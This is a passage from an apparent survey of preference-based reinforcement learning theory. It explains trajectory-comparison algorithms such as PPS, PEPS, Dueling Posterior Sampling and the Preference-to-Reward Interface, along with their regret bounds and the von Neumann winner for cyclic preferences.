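Both rollouts start in the same state and follow the same policy after the first action, so any systematic difference between them is due to that action. RRR and RRL in the three-step example were such a pair. The rollouts also show the judge what happened after each action, which it would have to predict if it compared the actions directly.

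Some of the credit problem remains. Later transitions are random, so the better action can lose a comparison by bad luck. The result also depends on the policy that takes over after the action. If the current policy never wipes the table, fetching a cloth looks like a waste of time, and the learner may reject it. Repeating the loop can correct this, but only if the policy learns to wipe the table when it has a cloth.

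The method also needs a way to return the environment to state $x$, and it needs many comparisons because, as Wirth and Fürnkranz point out, each one updates a single pair of actions in a single state. In the cancer simulation, Busa-Fekete and colleagues ran 800 episodes for every policy update. An algorithm by Wirth and Fürnkranz uses each comparison to update many states by estimating the probability that each choice caused the result. This requires fewer comparisons but reintroduces the credit assignment problem.

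### Working backwards from the last step

Xu and colleagues proved the first guarantees for learning from trajectory comparisons with a finite number of steps and comparisons. Their Preference-based Policy Search (PPS) solves the cloth problem by learning the last step first. In every state that can occur at the last step, it runs a dueling bandit over the actions and keeps the winner. It then moves to the states one step earlier, where each duel compares two rollouts that differ in the first action and then follow the policy already found. The learner has therefore already learned how to use a cloth when it decides whether to fetch one.

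With ten states and two actions, PPS runs ten two-armed bandits instead of one bandit with 1,024 arms. It requires a simulator that can start in any state and a judge who can compare the later parts of two episodes.

It also requires a link between winning and value, because the action that wins more often isn't always the one with the higher average return. Xu and colleagues give the example of a policy that returns 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, against one that always returns 0.01. The risky policy is worth ten times as much on average, but a judge who makes no mistakes prefers it only 10% of the time. With such a judge, three policies can even beat one another in a cycle. Their assumption rules this out. For any state $x$ and any two policies with $V^{\pi_1}(x) > V^{\pi_2}(x)$,

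$$P(\pi_1 \text{ beats } \pi_2 \text{ from } x) - \tfrac{1}{2} \;\ge\; C_0\left(V^{\pi_1}(x) - V^{\pi_2}(x)\right),$$

where $C_0$ is a positive constant. If $C_0 = 0.5$, a policy worth 0.1 more has to win at least 55% of the time.

The assumption holds when the winning margin between two trajectories is proportional to the difference in their returns, because averaging over random outcomes then gives a margin proportional to the difference in value. It also holds when transitions are deterministic and the better trajectory always wins with the same probability above one half. It can fail when transitions are random and each pair of trajectories follows the Bradley–Terry model. If the hidden scores equal the returns, the risky policy in the example wins 52% of the time, as it should. If the scores are a thousand times the returns, so that the judge almost never errs, the risky policy wins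 10% of the time. Greater accuracy hurts here because the learner can infer the size of a difference in returns only from how often the judge errs.

### How errors add up

A mistake at a late step affects every earlier comparison whose rollouts pass through it, so one might expect errors to compound. They only add. If $\hat\pi$ is the policy that PPS finds and $\pi^*$ is the best policy, then

$$V^{\pi^*}(x_1) - V^{\hat\pi}(x_1) = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_{x_h \sim \pi^*}\left[Q^{\hat\pi}(x_h, \pi^*(x_h)) - V^{\hat\pi}(x_h)\right],$$

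where the states $x_h$ are those that the best policy would visit. Each term compares the best policy's action with the learner's action when $\hat\pi$ takes over afterwards, and this is the contest that the bandit in that state has already decided. If every bandit is accurate to within $\varepsilon/H$, the total loss is at most $\varepsilon$.

For example, suppose one route is worth 0.50 when followed perfectly, but the learner gets only 0.48 from it because of a poor choice late on the route. Another route is worth 0.49. An accurate comparison at the start picks the second route, so the learner loses 0.01 instead of the 0.02 it would have lost on the first. Earlier choices can avoid a late mistake, and they add to the loss only when they are themselves wrong.

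The drawback is that each bandit must be accurate to within $\varepsilon/H$ rather than $\varepsilon$. Halving a bandit's error takes about four times as many duels, so this accuracy takes about $H^2$ times as many. PPS therefore needs about $H^2SA/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons in total, ignoring a logarithmic factor.

The argument fails if the link between winning and value does not hold in a late state. The bandit there may then settle on an action that wins often but is worth much less than another, and more duels will not correct this. Xu and colleagues leave to future work the case where their assumption holds only approximately.

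### Learning without a simulator

Preference-based Exploration and Policy Search (PEPS), also by Xu and colleagues, needs no simulator and works on one target state at a time. It assigns an artificial reward of 1 for reaching the target and 0 for everything else. The learner can observe this reward, so an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can learn to reach the target. When an episode reaches the target, the learner takes one of the two actions to be compared, then follows its current policy until the episode ends. The next time it reaches the target, it takes the other action, and the judge compares what followed in the two episodes.

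Some states are almost impossible to reach, so PEPS's mistakes there have little effect on the expected return. Returns lie between 0 and 1, so mistakes in a state that no policy reaches with probability above $\varepsilon/2S$ lower the expected return by at most $\varepsilon/2S$. Mistakes in all such states together lower it by at most $\varepsilon/2$.

Xu and colleagues count steps and comparisons separately because a person's time usually costs more than running the environment. They analyse two versions of PEPS. One stops working on a state as soon as its bandit is accurate enough, which saves comparisons. The other keeps comparing until it has used all the episodes set aside for that state, which saves steps because larger errors are acceptable in states it rarely reaches. The table gives the order of each bound, without constants and logarithms, and its value for 20 states, 4 actions,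 5 steps and $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

| | Comparisons | Example | Steps | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound for any algorithm | $SA/\varepsilon^2$ | 8,000 | $HSA/\varepsilon^2$ | 40,000 |
| PPS, with a simulator | $H^2SA/\varepsilon^2$ | 200,000 | $H^3SA/\varepsilon^2$ | 1 million |
| PEPS, stopping early | $H^2SA/\varepsilon^2$ | 200,000 | $H^3S^2A/\varepsilon^3 + H^3S^4A/\varepsilon$ | 1 billion |
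| PEPS, using every episode | $HS^2A/\varepsilon^2$ | 800,000 | $H^2S^2A/\varepsilon^2 + H^3S^4A/\varepsilon$ | 800 million |

The example has about a trillion deterministic policies, so even 800,000 comparisons is far better than treating each policy as an arm. The lower bounds carry over from ordinary reinforcement learning, where the learner sees the rewards. PPS and the early-stopping version of PEPS exceed the lower bound on comparisons by a factor of $H^2$. Their number of comparisons matches the best upper bound on episodes that Xu and colleagues cite for learners that see rewards. By that measure, hiding the rewards makes learning only slightly harder when the learner can compare actions from the same state.

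Using every episode reduces the number of steps by only about 20% in the example, and it requires four times as many comparisons. Most of the steps come from the term $H^3S^4A/\varepsilon$, for learning to reach each state, which is the same for both versions. The leading terms alone differ by a factor of $H/\varepsilon$, which is 50 in the example, but the total number of steps would fall by that much only at a much smaller $\varepsilon$.

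Pacchiano and colleagues object that the guarantee depends on a dueling bandit subroutine that works only under strong stochastic transitivity and the stochastic triangle inequality. The general theorems accept any subroutine that finds a good enough arm in a bounded number of duels. But the explicit rates in the table depend on transitivity, and the rate for using every episode depends on the triangle inequality as well.

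### Results in small simulations

Xu and colleagues tested PEPS on two small problems with simulated judges. The first is a 4×4 grid where the learner moves right or down from one corner to the opposite corner, and three random squares carry a reward of 1/3 each. The second has 20 states, 5 steps and random transitions. They compared PEPS with Dueling Posterior Sampling, which estimates the hidden rewards, and with EPMC, which uses preferences to build a substitute for Q-values.

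When the judge almost never erred, PEPS nearly always found the best route through the grid. With a much noisier Bradley–Terry judge, a route worth 1/3 more won only 58% of the time, and the results of all three methods varied widely. In the problem with random transitions, PEPS beat the other two methods by more than two standard deviations. It did so even with the nearly error-free judge, although random transitions can violate the assumption behind its guarantee in that case. With an extremely noisy judge, PEPS was no better than the other methods on the grid but still beat them on the other problem.

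The learners had between two and eight episodes per state. In the grid this is at most 120 episodes, or 60 comparisons, far fewer than the bounds require. The experiments therefore show that the approach can work with little data on easy problems, but they hardly test the guarantees. Xu and colleagues also replaced the exploration algorithm from their proofs with a simpler one, and compared actions in whatever state an episode reached, not just in the target state. They tuned PEPS but ran both rivals with default settings. Because the rivals were designed to keep regret low, they also had to adapt them to find a good policy. Some of PEPS's lead may come from these choices.

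### States that occur only once

Comparing actions by rollout requires at least two visits to the same state, one for each action. A simulator can restore a state directly, but PEPS has to reach it again in a new episode. If even the best policy for reaching a state gets there in only 1% of episodes, one comparison takes about 200 episodes. A state that includes a camera image or a full medical history may never recur exactly, so PEPS might never collect the second trajectory. Restoring the state isn't always possible either, since a doctor cannot return a patient to the third month of treatment to try a different dose.

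A model that ranks actions from features of the state, like the one Fürnkranz and colleagues train, lets the learner act in states it has never encountered. The two rollouts in each training comparison must still start from the same state. If their starting states are merely similar, one trajectory can be preferred because it started from a better position, as happened with the video clips that Christiano and colleagues showed people.

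Even with perfect resets, the method uses very little of what the judge has seen. Two 50-step rollouts contain 100 action choices, but the comparison updates only the first choice in each.

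## Inferring step rewards from trajectory comparisons, with regret guarantees

A learner can use all 100 of those choices if it assumes that each step has a hidden reward and that the judge compares the trajectories' total rewards. Each comparison constrains the rewards of the steps where the two trajectories differ, and the learner can solve for the rewards much like solving simultaneous equations. The two trajectories no longer have to start in the same state, and old comparisons stay useful when the policy changes.

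### Solving for the rewards

In the three-step example, the judge prefers RRL to RLR 57.4% of the time. Inverting the Bradley–Terry formula turns a win rate $p$ into a difference in hidden scores:

$$s(A) - s(B) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

A win rate of 57.4% gives a lead of 0.3. The two trajectories differ at two steps, so 0.3 is the sum of two unknown differences. Suppose the learner also compares RRR with RLR, and RRR wins 66.8% of the time. The formula gives a lead of 0.7, and because these trajectories differ only at step 2, R must be worth 0.7 more than L there. Subtracting 0.7 from 0.3 leaves −0.4 for choosing L over R at step 3. The learner can therefore infer that R is better at step 3, although it has never compared two trajectories that differ only at that step. The difference between R and L at step 1 remains unknown because the action there never varied.

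The arithmetic assumes exact win rates, but estimating them precisely takes many comparisons. After $n$ repeats, a win rate near one half has a standard error of about $0.5/\sqrt{n}$, so putting 57.4% two standard errors above 50% takes roughly 180 repeats. Subtracting one estimate from another combines their errors, so the learner needs about 215 repeats of each comparison, or 430 in total, to put −0.4 two standard errors below zero. Comparing RRR directly with RRL would take about 104. The indirect route takes about four times as many comparisons here, but it also gives an estimate for step 2, and the direct comparison may not be available when transitions are random.

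### Dueling Posterior Sampling

Novoseller, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into an algorithm and proved the first regret guarantee for it. They describe a trajectory by its visit counts, a list of how many times the agent took each action in each state. With $S$ states and $A$ actions, the list has $SA$ entries. The trajectory's return is the sum of these counts, each multiplied by the hidden reward for that state and action. A comparison of two trajectories depends only on $x$, the difference between their lists.

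Their proof uses a simpler rule than Bradley–Terry, in which the win probability is $\tfrac{1}{2} + r \cdot x$, where $r$ is the list of hidden rewards, scaled to keep the probability between 0 and 1. If the learner records a win as $y = \tfrac{1}{2}$ and a loss as $y = -\tfrac{1}{2}$, then $y$ equals $r \cdot x$ on average, and estimating $r$ is a linear regression:

$$\hat r = \Big(\lambda I + \sum_i x_i x_i^\top\Big)^{-1} \sum_i y_i x_i.$$

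The constant $\lambda$ pulls rewards towards zero where there is little data.

The three-step example shows how the regression assigns credit. With $\lambda = 1$, a single win for RRL over RLR gives R a lead of 0.2 at step 2 and L a lead of 0.2 at step 3, much as the crude rule credits everything the winner did. If RRR then beats RLR, R's lead at step 2 rises to 0.36 and L's lead at step 3 falls to 0.09. The second comparison contains no direct evidence about step 3, since both trajectories end with R, but L's lead there falls because step 2 now explains more of the first result. After many repeats of both comparisons, R correctly leads at step 3.

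The regression also gives a probability distribution over the rewards. The distribution is narrow for combinations of rewards that many comparisons have tested, and it stays wide for the rewards at step 1. Each round uses it as follows:

1. Draw one possible set of transition probabilities and one possible set of rewards, and compute the best policy for them.
2. Make fresh draws of both, and compute a second policy.
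3. Run each policy for one episode and have the judge compare the two trajectories.
4. Update the distribution over transitions from what happened, and the distribution over rewards from the judge's answer.

Some draws will give L a high reward at step 1, so the learner will try L and find out whether its reward is high. This is Thompson sampling applied to rewards and transitions instead of to the win rate of each pair of arms.

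Novoseller and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the expected regret grows at the rate

$$S\sqrt{2AT\log A},$$

where $T$ counts individual steps. The regret is an average over problems drawn from the learner's initial distribution. The rate also holds only in the limit, because the proof needs the estimated transitions to have converged, so it gives no guarantee after any particular number of episodes.

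Novoseller and colleagues' proof uses the ratio of a round's squared regret to the information the round provides about the best policy. They show that this ratio is eventually at most $SA/2$, so the learner can't keep incurring regret without learning. The total information to be learned is at most $SH\log A$, the logarithm of the number of deterministic policies when the action may depend on the step as well as the state. They needed this argument because the usual proofs for linear bandits assume that every high-regret observation is informative. Here the learner incurs regret for both trajectories but learns only from their difference, so two trajectories that are bad in the same way add a lot of regret and provide almost no information.

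The rate is loose. With 20 states, 4 actions and 5 steps per trajectory, as before, the formula gives a regret of about 67,000 after a million total steps, out of a possible 100,000. After 100 million steps it gives 7% of the maximum, but by then the judge has made 10 million comparisons.

In experiments the algorithm learned much faster than that. Novoseller and colleagues tested it on random decision processes with 10 states, on Mountain Car, and on RiverSwim, a six-state problem in which a small nearby reward can keep the learner from finding a larger one upstream. Software generated the preferences by comparing the trajectories' total rewards, with several levels of noise. Dueling Posterior Sampling clearly beat EPMC and came close to a posterior sampling algorithm that received the true reward at every step. EPMC was a weak baseline, however, because it explores by taking random actions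 and assumes that both trajectories start in the same state.

The algorithm also worked when the proof's assumptions did not hold. Most of the simulated judges followed the Bradley–Terry model rather than the linear rule, and episodes in Mountain Car vary in length. Replacing the linear regression with a Gaussian process, a more flexible model with no complete regret proof, often gave the best results. In RiverSwim, most versions did better with a slightly noisy judge than with a nearly perfect one. Novoseller and colleagues attribute this to the distracting reward, which is harder for the algorithm to abandon when every comparison favours it.

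### Scores that are not sums over steps

Suppose someone judges a kitchen robot by how many dishes it cleans and whether it breaks any. Breakage is a yes-or-no fact about the whole episode, so a second broken dish adds no further penalty. The robot should therefore be careful until it breaks a dish, after which it can hurry.

Pacchiano and colleagues describe each trajectory with $d$ features, which can include facts of this kind. The hidden score is a weighted sum of the features, $s(\tau) = \phi(\tau)\cdot w$. The learner is given $\phi$ but must estimate the weights $w$, so it now assigns credit among features. It can learn that breakage affects the score without identifying which movement caused it, and it uses its transition model to work out which actions lead to breakage.

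In each round, the learner fits $w$ to all past comparisons by maximum likelihood and constructs a confidence ellipsoid around the estimate. The ellipsoid is narrow in directions where the compared trajectories have often differed and wide in the others. The learner keeps every policy that could still be the best, meaning that no other policy beats it by more than the uncertainty allows. From these policies, it picks the two whose difference in score is most uncertain and runs one episode of each.

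Choosing the most uncertain pair of plausible policies limits regret as well as providing information. With high probability, the best policy is among the plausible ones, so the uncertainty about how far any plausible policy falls short of it is no larger than the uncertainty about the chosen pair. As comparisons reduce this largest uncertainty, they also reduce the possible regret of every remaining policy.

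If the learner knows the transition probabilities, the regret is of order $d\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ rounds, ignoring logarithms and constants that depend on the size of the scores. This nearly matches the lower bound for linear bandits. (The abstract includes an extra factor of $SH$ that the theorem does not have.) With unknown transitions, the bound is of order

$$\kappa d\sqrt{T} + H^2\sqrt{SAdT} + H^{3/2}S\sqrt{AdT}.$$

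The last two terms come from having to learn the transitions. The constant $\kappa$ measures how flat the Bradley–Terry curve becomes at large score differences, where even a big change in score hardly changes the win rate. It is about 150 if scores can differ by up to 5, and about 22,000 if they can differ by up to 10.

The proof is hard because there are so many history-dependent policies. With ten states, two actions and five steps, there are about 1.7 million possible histories, and a policy must specify an action for each one. The estimates have to be accurate for all policies at once, and the usual way to guarantee this adds a term to the error bound that grows with the logarithm of the number of policies. That logarithm is about 35 for policies that depend only on the current state and step, but more than a million for policies that depend on the whole history. Pacchiano and colleagues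 avoid most of this increase by counting only policies that are optimal for some weight vector $w$. Similar weight vectors can be counted together, so the logarithm grows roughly in proportion to $d$.

This solves the statistical problem but leaves the computational one. The learner still has to search those policies for the most uncertain pair.

### When to ask the judge

Many algorithms already learn from rewards, and *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) reuses them for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Its Preference-to-Reward Interface sits between the judge and an ordinary reward-based algorithm. Whenever the algorithm needs a reward, the interface provides an estimate, and it queries the judge only when necessary.

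The interface keeps a set of reward functions that fit the judge's answers so far, and a reference trajectory $\tau_0$ from a random policy. To score a new trajectory $\tau$, it checks how much the score difference between $\tau$ and $\tau_0$ varies across the set. If the variation is small enough, it returns the difference given by any function in the set. Otherwise, the judge compares $\tau$ with $\tau_0$ many times. The interface then converts the win rate into a score difference, returns it, and drops the reward functions that no longer fit.

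In the three-step example, let RLR be the reference. Once the judge has compared it with RRL and RRR, every remaining function that adds up step rewards puts RLL about 0.4 below RLR, because RRL is about 0.4 below RRR and both pairs differ only in switching from R to L at step 3. The interface can therefore return −0.4 for RLL without the judge. It can't do this for LLR, because no comparison has varied the action at step 1.

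Two simpler designs have obvious drawbacks. If the judge supplied every reward, the number of comparisons would grow with the length of training, and training would stop each time to wait for an answer. If the learner fitted the whole reward function first, it would have to explore the environment thoroughly before it knew what was worth exploring. With the interface, the ordinary algorithm does the exploring and needs no more episodes than it would with true rewards. Wang and colleagues prove that the number of comparisons is at most of order

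$$\frac{d^2}{\alpha^2 g^2}.$$

Here $d$ is the eluder dimension, roughly the number of times a new trajectory's score can differ substantially from what the earlier scores predict. When the score is a weighted sum of features, $d$ is about the number of features. The ordinary algorithm can tolerate a reward error of $g$, and $\alpha$ is the smallest slope of the curve that turns score differences into win probabilities. The interface asks the judge about roughly $d$ trajectories and repeats each comparison about $d/(\alpha^2g^2)$ times.

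For small problems with finitely many states, this gives $H^3SA/\varepsilon^2$ episodes and $H^2S^2A^2/(\alpha^2\varepsilon^2)$ comparisons. With 20 states, 4 actions, 5 steps and an error of at most a tenth of the largest return, that is about 40,000 episodes and 17 million comparisons, ignoring constants and logarithms. If the judge had to supply all 200,000 step rewards to the same accuracy, it would take about 500 million comparisons.

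However, the judge in this result compares the immediate rewards of single steps, so there is no credit assignment to do. For whole trajectories, Wang and colleagues combine the interface with a more complicated algorithm, and $\alpha$ becomes the main difficulty. If each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, ten-step trajectories can differ by 10 in total reward, which makes the factor $1/\alpha^2$ about 485 million. This factor grows exponentially with the horizon. Wang and colleagues suspect that a finer analysis could avoid this growth, since few comparisons involve the flattest part of the curve.

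The repeats are also a problem in practice. The calculation treats each answer as an independent draw, but a person who sees the same two clips again will probably give the same answer. Wang and colleagues raise a similar doubt about an extension in which the judge ranks many copies of two items at once.

### When the odds don't determine the best policy

All these methods assume that the learner knows the link function, the curve that turns a difference in scores into a win probability. Wang and colleagues show with two small examples that if the link function is unknown, the best policy can be impossible to identify, even from unlimited comparisons.

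The first has three possible outcomes. The best beats the middle one 70% of the time, the middle beats the worst 80% of the time, and the best beats the worst 90.3% of the time. The Bradley–Terry curve fits these numbers, and so does a curve made of straight lines that flattens when the gap exceeds 0.3. The two curves imply different scores:

| | Bradley–Terry curve | Straight-line curve |
|---|---|---|
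| Best outcome | 0.847 | 0.200 |
| Middle outcome | 0 | 0 |
| Worst outcome | −1.386 | −0.300 |
| Gamble: 61% best, 39% worst | −0.024 | 0.005 |

One action leads to the middle outcome for certain, and the other leads to the gamble. The certain outcome is better under the first curve and the gamble is better under the second, but every comparison between outcomes has the same odds under both. (The printed proof has the gamble's two probabilities reversed, which would make the certain outcome better under both curves.) The example rules out a general guarantee, but it doesn't show a serious practical loss, because a learner that assumes the wrong curve loses only about 1% of the range of scores.

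In the second, more damaging example, the link function is a step, so the better outcome always wins. The judge's answers then show only the order of the three outcomes, not the distances between them. Scores of 0.5, 0 and −1 and scores of 1, 0 and −0.5 both fit the answers. A gamble with equal chances of the best and worst outcomes is worth −0.25 under the first set and +0.25 under the second. If the learner has to choose between the gamble and the middle outcome, a wrong guess loses 0.25, a sixth of the range of scores.

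Both examples depend on randomness in the environment. If each policy always produced its own fixed trajectory, ranking the trajectories would be enough, since the learner could choose the policy whose trajectory ranks highest. With random transitions, the learner also needs to know how much better one trajectory is than another.

Wang and colleagues also treat preferences that no hidden score can explain, which call for a different definition of the best policy.

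### Random exploration and batches of questions

*Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) addresses the search for the most uncertain pair of policies. This uncertainty isn't a sum of step rewards, so the learner can't work backwards from the last step, and the search is intractable even with few states.

Their algorithm, Randomized Preference Optimization, avoids the search by randomizing the reward weights. It fits the weights to past comparisons, adds noise that is larger in directions with less data, and uses an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm to find a good policy for the resulting rewards. The judge then compares one trajectory from this policy with one from the previous round's policy. The randomized weights overestimate the value of the best policy often enough to keep the learner exploring.

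The regret is of order $\sqrt{\kappa d^3T}$, ignoring logarithms. It grows faster with the number of features $d$ than the bound of Pacchiano and colleagues, as is usual with random exploration, but $\kappa$ now appears under a square root. A second version draws its rewards around zero instead of around the current estimate. It can perform badly throughout training, but its final policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the best after about $\kappa d^3/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons. The researchers calculate that the Preference-to-Reward Interface needs $\kappa^2d^3/\varepsilon^2$. With 10 features, scores that differ by at most 5 and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, these formulas give about 600,000 comparisons for the second version and 90 million for the Preference-to-Reward Interface.

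A person would also have to answer one question per round, and training would pause until each answer arrived. The batched version collects pairs of trajectories without feedback until they would increase a measure of total information by a fixed factor. It then selects the most informative pairs one at a time, stops when the selection is as informative as the whole batch, and requests comparisons for all the selected pairs at once. The number of batches grows only as $d\log T$. The total number of questions may not fall, because in the worst case any learner with regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ needs a number of comparisons proportional to $T$.

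Schlaginhaufen and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simulated cart that has to keep a pole upright. A simulated judge answered the algorithm's questions using the task's reward function. All the versions performed nearly as well as an ordinary algorithm trained on that reward, and the version that selected its questions performed best and asked far fewer. Balancing a pole is an easy task, and the judge followed the model that the algorithm assumed, so the result mainly shows that the method can be implemented.

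### Finding one good policy

Regret counts every poor episode during training. When training takes place in a simulator or with paid raters, only the final policy matters, so the learner can try bad policies that are informative. *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2026) therefore bounds the simple regret, the final policy's shortfall.

Posterior Sampling for Preference Learning works much like Dueling Posterior Sampling but starts from an existing set of comparisons. It uses two numbers to describe the rater who supplied them: how consistently the rater chooses the trajectory that seems better to them, and how close their idea of the reward is to the true one. The algorithm treats answers from a careful rater with the wrong idea differently from answers from a careless rater with the right one.

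After $K$ further episodes, the simple regret is at most of order $\sqrt{S^2AH^3/K}$. The full bound also shrinks exponentially with the number of existing comparisons, which seems too good to hold in general. The proof builds its initial policy by counting how often each action appears in winning and losing trajectories, which is the crude credit rule again. Suppose the existing data contain only RRL against RLR, and the state records the earlier actions. After two R's, L has more wins than losses, so the rule picks L at step 3, and more data of the same kind strengthen the mistake. The exponential decrease must therefore depend on varied comparisons, but the bound includes only their number and the rater's competence.

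The exact probability distributions are hard to compute, so Agnihotri and colleagues run an approximation. They refit the model to a random subset of the comparisons, with some noise added to the initial assumptions, and treat each fit as one draw. In RiverSwim and Mountain Car, this version had lower regret than Dueling Posterior Sampling and the algorithm of Pacchiano and colleagues. It was given 1,000 comparisons at the start, along with the rater's level of competence. Dueling Posterior Sampling also started with those comparisons, but the third algorithm started with none, so its higher regret is weak evidence about the algorithms themselves.

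### Several imperfect judges

Most projects collect comparisons from more than one judge, and the judges don't share exactly the same standard. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, suppose that $M$ judges compare every pair of trajectories. Each judge's win probabilities may differ from those of an ideal judge, as long as the differences add up to no more than $\omega$ over $K$ episodes. Their algorithm has regret of order

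$$\sqrt{K/M} + \omega,$$

and they prove that no algorithm can do better, apart from logarithmic factors and factors that don't involve $K$, $M$ or $\omega$.

Adding judges averages out the random error in the first term but not the bias in the second. Over 10,000 episodes, using four judges instead of one reduces the first term from 100 to 50. If each judge is off by one percentage point on average, $\omega$ is 100, and adding 12 more judges lowers the total only from 150 to 125. If the bias is constant, $\omega$ grows in proportion to $K$, so the learner never fully closes the gap to the best policy.

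Simply pooling the answers can be much worse. Shi and colleagues construct a problem in which a standard optimistic algorithm that ignores the bias has regret of order $\omega\sqrt{K}$. With the same numbers, that is 10,000, the maximum possible. The algorithm becomes confident in a slightly wrong estimate and keeps choosing policies that exploit the error. The remedy is to give less weight to comparisons from episodes where the learner was still very uncertain, because a small bias does the most damage there.

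In this result, every comparison is between the learner's trajectory and one from a fixed reference policy. Regret measures the shortfall in the learner's chance of winning, rather than the usual shortfall in average score.

### Which algorithms can be run

The table sets out what researchers have run and how far the proofs cover it.

| Method | Experiments | Distance between proof and practice |
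|---|---|---|
| Dueling Posterior Sampling | Small simulations with 6 to 100 states | The proof assumes a linear link and holds only in the limit |
| Dueling RL (Pacchiano and colleagues) | RiverSwim and Mountain Car, by Agnihotri and colleagues | The search for the most uncertain pair is intractable in general |
| Preference-to-Reward Interface | None | Efficient for single-step comparisons in small problems, with no such result for whole trajectories |
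| Randomized Preference Optimization | Simulated cart and pole | The proof requires a near-optimal policy for each set of rewards, which the algorithm used in the test doesn't guarantee |
| Posterior Sampling for Preference Learning | RiverSwim, Mountain Car and image generation | The experiments replace the exact distribution with repeated fits |
| Multiple imperfect judges (Shi and colleagues) | None | The algorithm relies on optimisation subroutines that may be available only approximately |

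The image generation test is the largest of these. Agnihotri and colleagues used a dataset of more than 500,000 human choices between two generated pictures, and treated the steps that turn random noise into a picture as the trajectory. They left out the algorithm of Pacchiano and colleagues because its confidence sets grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. Over five runs, their method produced pictures with higher estimated rewards than Dueling Posterior Sampling did.

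Among the methods in the table that anyone has run, every guarantee assumes that the hidden score is a weighted sum of features known in advance. When there are only a few states, visit counts can serve as these features. In larger problems, the designer has to choose the features, and more comparisons can't make up for a missing feature. If people dislike a noisy robot and no feature measures noise, the learner will attribute their dislike to whatever else the noisy trajectories have in common.

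## Theory for preferences that run in cycles

Most of the methods above look for the policy with the highest average hidden score, but that policy doesn't always win the most comparisons. Xu and colleagues proved that there may be no policy that beats all the others, because policies can beat one another in a cycle even when every trajectory has a true score and the judge never errs.

### Three policies and a judge who never errs

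Suppose a task has three policies. Policy A returns 2, 4 or 9 with equal probability, policy B returns 1, 6 or 8, and policy C returns 3, 5 or 7. The judge sees one trajectory from each of two policies and picks the one with the higher return. When A meets B, there are nine equally likely cases:

| Winner | B returns 1 | B returns 6 | B returns 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A returns 2 | A | B | B |
| A returns 4 | A | B | B |
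| A returns 9 | A | A | A |

A wins five of the nine pairings against B. B wins five of nine against C, three when it returns 8 and two when it returns 6. C wins five of nine against A, because 3 beats 2, and 5 and 7 each beat both 2 and 4. So A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each about 56% of the time.

All three policies return 5 on average, so a learner that maximises expected return could choose any of them. If A's 9 were 900, its average return would rise to 302, but C would still beat A five times in nine, and the other comparisons would also stay the same, because 9 was already the highest return.

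Win rate and expected return can also conflict when preferences don't form a cycle. The risky policy from Xu and colleagues returns 1 in 10% of episodes and 0 otherwise, so its average return is ten times that of the safe policy, which always returns 0.01. The risky policy still wins only 10% of comparisons, because a loss by 0.01 counts as much as a win by 0.99.

The choices of a judge who sometimes errs give some information about how much the returns differ. If the winning margin were proportional to the difference in return, the original A, B and C would tie, because their average returns are equal. With a Bradley–Terry judge whose scores equal the returns, the cycle is weaker but remains. A beats B 50.3% of the time, and B beats C and C beats A 53.0% of the time each.

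Showing the judge more episodes at once also brings the two goals closer together. If the judge compared totals over ten episodes from each policy, the risky policy would win 65% of the time instead of 10%, because it needs only one success in ten. With totals over 100 episodes, it would win more than 99.9% of the time, but each comparison then uses 10 or 100 times as many episodes.

### Disagreement among judges

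Cycles can also come from a group of people who disagree. Suppose a third of users rank three options A, B, C from best to worst, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Two-thirds of users then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A, although each user's preferences are consistent. Individuals can be inconsistent too. Wang and colleagues cite the psychologist Amos Tversky, who found intransitive preferences in experiments in 1969.

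A reward model can't represent a cycle, because A's score would have to be above B's, B's above C's, and C's above A's. With the users in this example, it would give the three options nearly equal scores, and small errors in the data would decide which scored highest. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) points out that a policy trained on such a model will choose the top option almost every time, however small its lead. In this example, two-thirds of users would have preferred one particular alternative to that option.

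### The von Neumann winner

*Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) proposes the von Neumann winner as the goal because one exists for any set of preferences. A von Neumann winner is a randomised choice that wins at least half the time against every option. Social choice theorists, who study how to combine many people's preferences, call it a minimax winner or a maximal lottery.

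The proof that one always exists treats the comparison as a game. Let $M_{ab} = 2p_{ab} - 1$, which is positive when $a$ beats $b$ more than half the time. One player picks a distribution $w$ over the options, the opponent picks a distribution $u$, and the first player receives $w^\top M u$ from the second. Von Neumann's minimax theorem says that the order in which they commit doesn't matter:

$$\max_w \min_u w^\top M u = \min_u \max_w w^\top M u = v.$$

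Because $M_{ba} = -M_{ab}$, we can replace $w^\top M u$ with $-u^\top M w$ on the right, which gives

$$v = \min_u \max_w \left(-u^\top M w\right) = -\max_u \min_w u^\top M w = -v.$$

So $v = 0$, and the maximizing $w$ satisfies $w^\top M u \ge 0$ for every $u$. It therefore wins at least half the time against any opponent.

Suppose the learner plays the three policies above with probabilities $w_A$, $w_B$ and $w_C$. Against A, it gains when it plays C and loses the same amount when it plays B, so it needs $w_C \ge w_B$. Against B it needs $w_A \ge w_C$, and against C it needs $w_B \ge w_A$. Only equal probabilities satisfy all three conditions, so the von Neumann winner plays each policy a third of the time.

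When the margins in a three-way cycle differ, each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. In the table of four dueling bandit arms, suppose that D beats A 55% of the time. A, B and D then form a cycle, because A beats B 55% of the time and B beats D 90% of the time. The von Neumann winner plays A 80% of the time, B and D 10% each, and C never. It wins exactly half the time against A, B and D, and 57% of the time against C. B has by far the highest average win rate, but it gets the same probability as D, which loses to both B and C.

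If there is a Condorcet winner, it is the only von Neumann winner. The von Neumann winner also handles duplicates better than the Copeland and Borda winners do, which matters because many policies behave identically. Suppose a second policy differs from A only in a state that neither ever reaches. C now beats two policies instead of one, so it becomes the sole Copeland and Borda winner. The von Neumann winner splits A's one-third probability between the two copies.

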